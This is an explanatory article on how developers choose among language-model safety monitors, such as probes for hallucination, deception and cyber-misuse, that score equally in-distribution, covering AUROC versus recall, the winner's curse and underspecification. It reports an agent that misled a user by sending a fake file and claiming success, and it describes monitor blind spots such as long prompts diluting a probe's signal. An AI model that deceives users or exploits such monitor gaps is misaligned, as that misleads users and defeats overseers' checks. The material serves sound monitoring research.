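# Choosing among equally accurate safety monitors when in-distribution tests cannot tell them apart

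## What does it mean for safety monitors to tie?

A safety monitor is a system that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states for a failure such as hallucination, deception or misuse. When a score passes a threshold, the software around the model may block the answer, warn the user or send the case to a person. To build a monitor, a developer usually trains many versions on labelled examples and keeps the one that performs best on further examples from the same source. Quite often, several versions, and sometimes very many, perform almost equally well, and the developer still has to choose one to deploy. The choice matters because the tied versions can disagree sharply on text unlike their training examples.

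The choice of monitor matters more now than it did a year ago. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee the behaviour of increasingly autonomous AI agents, and that several properties that make those agents monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects more capable models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Developers would then have to rely more on monitors that use other signals.

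### What monitors detect, and what they are made of

A hallucination detector looks for statements that read well but lack support. In *Mycelium*, a survey of such detectors and their benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) count a claim as a hallucination if the available evidence does not support it, if it contradicts a given source, or if it conflicts with established facts. A claim can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a summary may contain a true statement that appears nowhere in the document, and whether it counts as a hallucination depends on whether the benchmark's labels are based on truth or on faithfulness to the source. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

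Deception detectors have a narrower target, since a report can be false without being deceptive. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of AI agents doing everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment applications. It counts a report as deceptive if the report materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. The agent may contradict the record of its actions, leave out a material fact it already had, or describe a problem evasively. An agent that admits its failure has not deceived anyone. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

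An uncertainty detector estimates only how likely an answer is to be wrong, not why. Misuse monitors examine what the user writes. For example, the monitors in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Any of these detectors can be a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on a language model's activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies every number in a list by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring with a second language model of comparable ability can double the cost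 of serving each request.

Developers can use a second language model as a monitor in two ways. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. A prompted model is a general-purpose model that receives the conversation with written instructions for judging it and returns a verdict. A token-probability score needs neither training nor a second model. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, and a low product suggests that the model is uncertain. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind as the baseline for judging trained uncertainty probes.

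### How one design becomes thousands of candidates

Before training a probe, the developer chooses which layer's activations it will take as input. Each layer produces one list of numbers per token, but the developer wants one score per answer, so they also choose how to pool the tokens: take the last one, average them all, keep the highest score, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each token. The probe's architecture may be a plain weighted sum or a small neural network. The labels for the training examples can come from people, another language model or an automatic comparison with reference answers. Finally, the developer picks a random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights of a neural network. A configuration is one complete set of such choices.

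Thirty layers, four pooling methods, five architectures and ten seeds give 30 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 6,000 candidates, and a second source of labels doubles that to 12,000. Real projects approach this scale. Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes, and Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe architectures from 100 different seeds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) is a much smaller study, but its two ways of fitting a probe, three pooling methods and 32-layer model still yield five kinds of probe and 160 possible probes for each behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio avoided training all 160 by choosing the layer with one kind of probe that takes little compute to train.

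Some of these choices clearly change the scores. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that takes its input from the activations of a separate "observer" model. Across four observers, averaging over the response tokens gave scores between 0.733 and 0.803, while using a single token near the end gave 0.632 to 0.703, so the two methods do not tie. Choices that leave the score unchanged are harder to make. Stacey and colleagues found that decisions about features, pooling and training labels had little visible effect on performance on data like the training data, but determined how well a probe performed on other data.

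### How developers score a monitor

Developers usually divide the labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the monitor's weights, and the validation set to choose among configurations and set the threshold. They hold back the test set until the end so that these choices do not inflate the final score. If the split is random, all three sets come from the same source, so the validation and test scores are in-distribution, meaning that they measure performance on new cases of a familiar kind. A random test set helps detect a monitor that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a peculiarity found throughout the collection.

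The most common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Bajwa and Poesio describe it as the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with equal scores counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every failure ranks above every harmless case, and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a developer can compare monitors whose raw scores are on different scales, and can do so before choosing a threshold.

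A deployed monitor needs a threshold, which determines its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) and its recall (the share of real failures it flags). Raising the threshold lowers both. The false positive rate has to be small because harmless cases are so numerous. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this by choosing a threshold that counted errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For the same reason, developers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) rely mainly on AUROC in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a study of lie detection, but acknowledge that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false positives to avoid penalising honest behaviour.

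A monitor can have an excellent AUROC but poor recall. A few harmless cases with very high scores barely lower the AUROC, but they can push the threshold above most of the real failures. The falsification probe that Zhang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. They set these rates per turn of the agent's work, not per run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length. Two monitors with the same AUROC may therefore perform very differently at the threshold used in deployment.

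### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer trained a monitor on and the data the monitor later receives. The new data, which researchers call out-of-distribution, may differ in subject, language, length or layout. It may also differ because users have learned to disguise what they want.

A change in prompt length alone can separate monitors that perform almost equally on short attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and chose thresholds on short prompts too. They then tested the probes on attacks of the usual length and on attacks placed before, after or among whole code repositories. One probe, which took a learned weighted average over all the tokens of a prompt, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. Another, which took such averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and kept the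 highest, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones. The difference in design is small, and its effect is easy to understand in hindsight, since averaging over a very long prompt can dilute the signal from a brief harmful request.

### A tie, and two monitors that share one

Two monitors m and n tie when their scores S(m) and S(n) on the same in-distribution data differ by no more than a stated tolerance ε, so that |S(m) − S(n)| ≤ ε. This definition requires a choice of score and tolerance. The score might be AUROC or recall at a 1% false positive rate, and monitors that tie on one may not tie on the other. The tolerance might reflect the random error of a finite validation set, or the smallest difference that anyone would act on. *Grounding Probes*, for instance, replaces its chosen recipe only if an alternative beats it by more than 0.015 on held-out data.

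Bajwa and Poesio's results show why the tolerance needs to be stated. Three of their probes for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, had in-distribution AUROCs of 0.976, 0.975 and 0.974. At a tolerance of 0.002, all three tie. At 0.001, the middle probe ties with each of the others, but they do not tie with each other. Comparing every candidate with the best score avoids this problem. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all the models of a given class that come within a tolerance of the best model or of some reference model.

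Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes tied exactly, each reaching the maximum AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples from the same source. Layers 12 and 13 also both scored 1.000 in the trial runs they used to choose a layer. They had decided to take the earliest of the best layers, so they took layer 12. That convention is sensible, but it doesn't show which layer would give the better detector on unfamiliar text.

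Suppose a developer wants a hallucination detector for an assistant that answers questions about documents. The validation set has 1,000 answers, half hallucinated and half supported by the document. Most of the hallucinated answers come from an old benchmark whose prompts all open with the same header line, while most of the supported ones come from ordinary chat, which has no header. The header appears in the prompts for 450 of the 500 hallucinated answers and 50 of the 500 supported ones.

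Monitor A checks whether the document supports the claims in the answer, and it correctly classifies 90% of hallucinated answers and 90% of supported ones. Monitor B flags an answer whenever the prompt has the header, and it is equally accurate on both kinds of answer. B relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the monitor should detect. The monitors also have the same AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor scores a random hallucinated answer above a random supported one, counting ties as half. Because both monitors output either 1 or 0, each ranks such a pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and gives the two answers equal scores with probability 0.18. Each monitor's AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

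Now the developer deploys the assistant, and every prompt is ordinary chat. Of the first 10,000 answers, 200 are hallucinated. Suppose A works as well as before. The header never appears, so B scores every answer 0.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: hallucinated answers flagged, of 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Validation: supported answers flagged, of 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Validation: AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
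| Deployment: hallucinated answers flagged, of 200 | 180 | 0 |
| Deployment: supported answers flagged, of 9,800 | 980 | 0 |
| Deployment: share of all answers judged correctly | 90% | 98% |
| Deployment: AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

B now gives every answer the same score, so it is useless at any threshold. Its plain accuracy has still risen to 98%, because hallucinations are rare and B never flags anything. A developer who watched only accuracy after deployment would conclude that B was the better monitor.

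A is the obvious choice here only because we know from the description what each monitor reads. A developer with real probes has weights and scores, and in this case the scores are identical. Bajwa and Poesio make the same point about real detectors, that in-distribution performance cannot distinguish a probe that has learned the behaviour from one that has learned something correlated with it. Their training examples also had a header, which instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, so they had the probes score only the tokens of the answer. They could do this because they knew which words would reveal the label. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification, meaning that a training and validation procedure can return many predictors with equivalent in-distribution scores. What, then, would justify choosing A before deployment shows the difference?

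## Can more validation data break the tie?

Whether labelling more examples from the same source will break a tie between two monitors depends on why they tie. In a statistical tie, one monitor is better on data of this kind, but the validation set is too small to show it, so more examples can settle the tie. In a metric tie, the monitors have nearly the same AUROC but differ in recall at the threshold the developer will use, so the developer mainly needs to compare them on a different score. In a population tie, the monitors would score the same on every example the source could supply, so no amount of data from that source will break the tie. Monitors A and B, one of which checked the document while the other looked for a header, were in a population tie.

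### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

Suppose monitors C and D classify the same 1,000 cases and disagree on 40. Every case is either a failure or harmless, so exactly one monitor is right whenever they disagree. C is right on 25 of the 40 and D on 15, which makes C one percentage point more accurate. On the other 960 cases they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect which is more accurate. A developer who only wants to compare the two can therefore label just the disagreements.

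McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases, also uses only the disagreements. If C and D were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either monitor. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here (25 − 15)²/(25 + 15) = 100/40 = 2.5. Two equally accurate monitors would produce a value at least that large about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), so C's lead could easily be luck. A ten-case lead is much better evidence when the monitors rarely disagree. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts the same 25 to 15 split with one of 11 to 1, which gives a statistic of 8.3 and a p-value of about 0.004.

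How many cases would settle the matter? Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, reduces to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of cases on which the monitors disagree, and g is the true gap in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 4% disagreement and a one-point gap, N is about 3,130. With 1,000 cases, the developer would detect that gap only about 35% of the time. Halving the gap roughly quadruples N, to about 12,500. More disagreement also increases N. At 20% disagreement, detecting a one-point gap requires about 15,700 cases. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the general point that, in language-processing research, a small test set can reliably reveal only large improvements.

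The developer would need even more cases if they tested each monitor on a separate set. Distinguishing accuracies of 90% and 91% would then take about 13,500 cases per monitor, because one set might happen to be harder than the other. Across 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same questions required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than testing them on separate ones. Even with shared questions, 11 of the 40 displayed rankings had too few questions to resolve the gap between the models. On a second leaderboard, the number of unresolved rankings rose from four of nine to six of nine once Kotawala accounted for similarities among questions on the same subject. Safety data are often grouped in a similar way. Ten answers from one conversation provide less information than ten independent examples, so a validation set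 may provide less information than its size suggests.

### The best of many candidates

McNemar's test assumes that the developer picked the two monitors before looking at their scores. A developer with thousands of configurations instead examines whichever scored highest. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to accept or reject model updates, explains that the winner's score is the highest of many noisy scores, so on average it exceeds what the winner will achieve on new data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction.

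The size of the effect is easy to estimate. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, consider K candidates that are all equally good and whose scores vary independently with standard deviation σ. The best score then exceeds the true value by about

σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. If every monitor has a true accuracy of 90% and the validation set has 1,000 cases, σ is about 0.95 points. The best of 10 would then score about 1.6 points too high, the best of 100 about 2.4, and the best of the 6,000 configurations counted earlier about 3.6. That last developer would report an accuracy of nearly 94% for a monitor no better than the rest.

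Independence is too strong an assumption for probes, which tend to make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of monitors disagrees on 4% of cases, the noise they don't share has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points. The top scorer among 100 equally accurate monitors would then exceed its true accuracy by about 1.2 points, which is still more than C's lead over D. A winner that beats the typical candidate by one point has therefore done about as well as the luckiest of those 100 would.

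McLatchie and Vehtari distinguish an inflated score from a bad choice. If the candidates really are equal on data from this source, picking the luckiest one doesn't reduce accuracy on that data, though the developer will be disappointed by the next set of results. The harm comes when noise makes a worse monitor score higher than a better one, which becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

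The simplest remedy is to score the chosen monitor once on cases not used to choose it, though this leaves fewer cases for both choosing and scoring. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares this split with using all the data for both steps and widening the margins of error to compensate. Either approach can be more efficient, depending on how much data the split would set aside and how strictly the developer has narrowed the set of candidates.

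Reusing the validation data can be an advantage when the developer later retrains the winning monitor and compares the new version with the old one, because the old version's lucky score counts against the replacement. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that an exact version of McNemar's test then keeps the risk of a false upgrade below its stated level, provided that the team settled how it would retrain each candidate before seeing the validation results. The old version's verdicts are already on file, so 256 new evaluations give 256 paired cases, instead of the 128 they would give if both versions had to be run. The paper's experiments are on language models, but the proof requires only right-or-wrong verdicts.

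### Equal AUROC, unequal recall

Two of Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes conversations, in which a model's actions could have serious consequences, had in-distribution AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968. These tie at a tolerance of 0.01. But at a 1% false positive rate, the first probe caught 39.8% of the high-stakes cases and the second caught 68.4%. The developer can see this difference in the existing validation data by comparing recall at that rate, although the test set has 500 harmless cases, so only about five of them determine where the 1% threshold falls.

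The ranking may also depend on how many false alarms the developer can tolerate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared a monitor that used only the words of a prompt with a probe on a model's activations. Their AUROCs were 0.940 and 0.945, respectively. With thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5%, the word-based monitor caught 38% of high-stakes prompts and the probe caught 50%. With a 10% limit, the word-based monitor caught slightly more, 67% compared with the probe's 65%. However, it also flagged 5% of harmless prompts while the probe flagged only 2%, which weakens the evidence for a reversal.

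In another of Gao's experiments, improving a monitor at its threshold lowered its AUROC. The monitor was a probe that predicted whether a small language model would refuse a request. When Gao retrained it to rank cases well only in the range up to 10% false positives, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have kept the old version. Gao treats the result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at a 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%.

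More data help with a metric tie in one respect, because setting a strict threshold takes many harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The actual false positive rate will exceed a limit α only if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring fraction α of all harmless cases, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To be 95% sure of staying within a 5% limit, the developer needs 59 independent harmless cases. A 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000. Bajwa and Poesio had fewer than 100 honest examples in their deception test set, so they could not report recall at a 1% false positive rate for the three probes that tied at an AUROC of 1.000.

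Gao points out that more calibration data reduce only the uncertainty about the threshold. They don't separate the scores of failures and harmless cases any further or make the calibration data more like deployment. In a test of AI agents that received malicious instructions through their tools, Gao used 100 independent harmless cases to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%. The probe then raised false alarms on 18.7% of the test cases. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce an excess that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases.

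### When more data only confirm the tie

If monitors A and B are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 18% of cases. A validation set of 1,000 cases would contain about 180 disagreements, with each monitor right on about 90. A set of a million would contain about 180,000, with each right on about 90,000. The random error in the measured accuracy gap shrinks from 1.3 percentage points to 0.04, so the developer becomes more certain that the two are equally accurate.

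If the monitors are not exactly tied, more validation data can lead the developer to choose the wrong one. Suppose the header had predicted the label slightly better, so that B was right 91% of the time. A small validation set might still have favoured A by luck, but a large one would have favoured B almost every time. Extra data from the same source help the developer choose the monitor that suits that source, which is the wrong goal if deployment differs.

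The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues are an example of the problem in a real system. The main training mixture had 3,175 prompts, all short except for 41 multi-turn conversations. The researchers chose both the seed and the threshold using validation data made up of short attacks and short ordinary prompts. The test data covered nine kinds of prompt, including long attacks, long ordinary prompts, attacks spread over several turns, disguised attacks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. No prompt appeared in more than one split. Even the short ordinary prompts differed slightly. Those for training came from one Google product and those for validation and testing came from another, and only the test set included coding requests. The researchers combined the errors into a weighted test loss, in which 0.025 means a weighted error rate of 2.5%.

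They kept the seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100 for each architecture. Its test loss was on average 0.008 lower than that of the seed with median validation loss, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Two of the ten architectures in their detailed results account for about 70% of the total gain, and for one architecture the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median one.

Much better seeds were often available. Picking the best seed on the test set would have cut the loss by about 0.021 on average, nearly three times as much as picking it on the validation data. For one architecture, the seed chosen on validation data had a test loss of 0.045, while another had 0.022. Some of this difference is the winner's curse again, since the best of 100 test scores is partly luck. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer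 to the best.

Architecture mattered far more than the seed. They report a test loss of 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, a gap 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. The gap probably overstates the benefit of a complex design, because their linear probe performed poorly on other datasets, with a median AUROC of 0.814 against 0.944 for a standard linear method in earlier work. They attribute this to a training set-up tuned for larger probes.

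The test set did not separate the best architectures either. Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds of each architecture, chose the seed with the lowest validation loss from each sample, and compared the test losses of the chosen seeds. Their rolling-means probe, which averages within a sliding window, beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well, 51% of the time. It won 48% of the time against a variant that takes the highest single-token scores instead of window averages. Kramár and colleagues think more seeds or a larger evaluation set might separate the three probes, so the tie may only reflect limited data. They selected the rolling-means probe because the variant's results were much more uncertain.

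### Short prompts and long ones

The attention probe, which averages over the whole prompt, missed most of the long attacks. The rest of the comparison with the rolling-means probe covers the attention probe's false alarms and combined error, and the results of two other probes.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
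|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-means (selected) | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 0.1% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The percentages for short attacks fit 43 and 37 misses out of 431, although these counts are inferred and the study lists larger datasets. A difference of six misses would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if the two probes gave different results on at most eight of the 431 attacks. On recall alone, this could be a statistical tie that a larger set of short attacks would resolve in favour of the rolling-means probe.

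But a developer also has to count false alarms, and the attention probe raised fewer of them on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so the attention probe's 0.4-point advantage in false alarms outweighs its 1.4-point disadvantage in missed attacks. More short prompts like these would have made a developer more confident in the attention probe, even though it misses seven out of eight long attacks.

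Even a test set that includes long attacks may not settle the choice if the developer looks only at the weighted error. Earlier in their study, Kramár and colleagues counted a missed attack one-fiftieth as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. With thresholds chosen under those weights, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks, yet its weighted error was 0.94%, close to the rolling-means probe's 0.88% and slightly better than the AlphaEvolve probe's 0.96%. They changed the weights because the probes were missing so many attacks.

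The direct way to remove the blind spot is to train on long prompts. This cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the team built a system to move them in and out. The rolling-means and AlphaEvolve probes came close to the same test error after training only on short prompts. The team also tried passing doubtful prompts to a larger model. Long prompts still influenced the choice of design, because AlphaEvolve received some long-prompt results as feedback during its search and the researchers settled on the rolling-means probe after seeing the test results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) later accepted that expense and trained their probe directly on long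 records of agents at work.

Testing on long prompts takes much less data than training on them. In a test of ten long attacks, at the measured rates, the attention probe would miss about nine and the rolling-means probe would probably miss none. A developer would have learned more from those ten prompts than from thousands of extra short ones. Kramár and colleagues knew to try long prompts because Gemini accepts them and users send them. The developer choosing between monitors A and B has no similar reason to suspect that a header line matters.

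## Why do equally accurate models behave differently on new data?

A developer may want a monitor that detects unsupported claims, but training only requires it to separate one set of labelled examples, and there is usually more than one way to do that. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as this gap between what people want from a model and what its training enforces. Statisticians had long known that many models can fit the same data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used image classifiers, medical models and language models to show how much this matters on new data.

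### What a pipeline selects for

A pipeline takes in training data, picks a predictor f from some class F, and checks f on held-out examples from the same source. It tries to minimise the in-distribution risk,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average loss ℓ over inputs X and labels Y drawn from the training distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Monitors A and B, the document checker and the header detector, both have a risk of 0.10 on the validation data.

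D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the Rashomon set of predictors in F with nearly the lowest risk. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This does no harm if they all make the same predictions on new data. If their predictions differ, the details of training determine which predictor the developer gets, and it may work badly even when F* contains one that would work well.

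A system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many, and the one a search program finds depends on where it starts. A linear probe that takes 4,096 activations as input and trains on 1,000 examples has about four unknowns per equation, so many different sets of weights can fit its training data equally well.

### Two kinds of failure

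Relying on a shortcut can also improve in-distribution accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues call the resulting failures structural. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs must use the ink. In deployment, the classifier would be used on lesions that no doctor had marked yet. In an underspecified failure, by contrast, a sound predictor scores just as well as one that uses the shortcut, but nothing in the pipeline selects the sound one.

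The header example can produce either failure. The choice between A and B is underspecified because they score the same. Suppose the developer adds a third monitor that flags an answer only if A and B both flag it, and that A and B make mistakes independently. On the validation data, A and B each catch 90% of hallucinated answers and flag 10% of supported ones, while the third monitor catches 81% and flags 1%. If false alarms are harmful enough, the third monitor is the better choice for data like this. In deployment, however, the header never appears, so the third monitor catches nothing.

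In a structural conflict, the sound monitor has a worse validation score than monitors that use a shortcut, so a developer who considers only the top scorers will never look at it. Retraining won't help much, because the same shortcut improves performance in every run. If the problem is underspecification, a sound monitor may already be among the tied candidates, and choosing it doesn't lower the validation score.

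D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example of improving a model without lowering its in-distribution performance. They found that the predictions of a model for acute kidney injury, which used hospital records, depended partly on the time of day when staff took measurements. This timing reflects the patient's health but also hospital routine, which can change. When they removed the timestamps and retrained the model, its in-distribution performance stayed the same.

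Sometimes several rules fit the training data equally well, but the training procedure still favors one of them. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a LessWrong post, describes fine-tuning a language model to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. Either the language or the type of text was enough to tell the examples apart. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model classified them by language. If every training run produces a model that relies on the same feature, a developer can retrain a monitor many times and get versions that agree with one another but are all wrong.

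### An epidemic with two futures

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are susceptible and I are infected. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Case counts from this period reveal the difference between β and 1/D but neither value separately. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20.

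The two versions separate later, as the disease runs out of people to infect. Let R = βD, the number of people whom one infected person would infect if everyone were susceptible. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R, since each infected person then infects one other on average. The model's equations also keep the quantity I/N + S/N − ln(S/N)/R constant throughout the epidemic. It starts at almost exactly 1, so substituting S/N = 1/R gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

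1 − (1 + ln R)/R

| | β = 0.4, D = 5 | β = 0.25, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Infected after 30 days, per 100,000 people, starting from one | about 400 | about 400 |
| R | 2 | 5 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 48% |

A hospital planner would need to know which version was right, but a month of case counts could not show that. More precise counts from the same month would improve the estimate of the 0.2 but give almost no information about the peak.

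D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the model was correct and the data contained no misleading feature. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The fitted values depended on the initial guess for D, and some pairs of values fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Drawing the initial guesses from a different distribution also changed the spread of forecasts. Similarly, when a developer trains many monitors to see how much they vary, the variation depends partly on how the developer chose to vary the training.

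Epidemiologists solve the problem with other evidence. Studies of how long patients carry the virus help determine D, and surveys of how often people meet help determine β.

### Retraining the same model

Nobody can list the near-optimal settings of a large neural network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They retrained each model several times with a small change, usually a new random seed, and confirmed that the versions performed almost equally well in-distribution. Then they ran a stress test on every version, which evaluates a specific behaviour that in-distribution tests do not check.

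They judged the results by three criteria. First, the versions should vary more on the stress test than in-distribution, or by as much as models of different designs do. Second, in-distribution scores should not predict the stress-test results. If they did, the versions would not really have been tied, and the developer could pick the highest scorer. Third, the differences should be systematic, meaning that some versions are better than others at the new task and not just luckier with the test cases.

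The image experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests included ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs.

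| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

Across ResNet-50 seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 2.4 on pixelated ones. If the scores were roughly normal, the best and worst of the 50 seeds would differ by about half a point on ImageNet and 11 points on pixelated images. Sampling error explains little of the spread on pixelated images, because with 50,000 test images it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its standard deviation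 was still about 20 times as large on images with altered contrast as on ImageNet.

ImageNet accuracy did not clearly predict accuracy on any of the corrupted sets. Its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could be chance, and 0.47 for BiT, which probably isn't. Choosing the BiT version with the best ImageNet score would therefore have helped somewhat on ObjectNet. The seeds also differed more on ObjectNet than they would have if errors were randomly distributed among them (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but not on ImageNet (p = 0.20).

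Underspecification also occurs in simple linear models, such as genetic risk scores, which are weighted sums over a person's genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that geneticists group them into clusters and keep one from each. Which one they keep hardly matters in the original population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All 1,000 performed about equally well on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data. On a non-British population, their performance varied far more, and the rank correlation between performance in the two populations was only 0.135. If the results were normally distributed, the better of two scores in the first population would also be better in the second about 55% of the time. The variants chosen by a standard method did slightly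 better than random choices in the first population and no better in the second.

For the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test measured whether a model was more likely to link "she" to professions that employ more women. It used sentences in which a pronoun might refer to someone named by profession, and the wording was enough to identify the right person. The correlation between a model's preferences and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy on the original task was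 almost unrelated to reliance on gender stereotypes (rank correlation 0.08), so a model could do the task well without them.

Some stress tests were more predictable than this. When the team fine-tuned the same five versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the standard test had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with accuracy on misspelled sentences. Its correlation with accuracy on HANS, a test for models that merely check whether two sentences share words, was 0.07.

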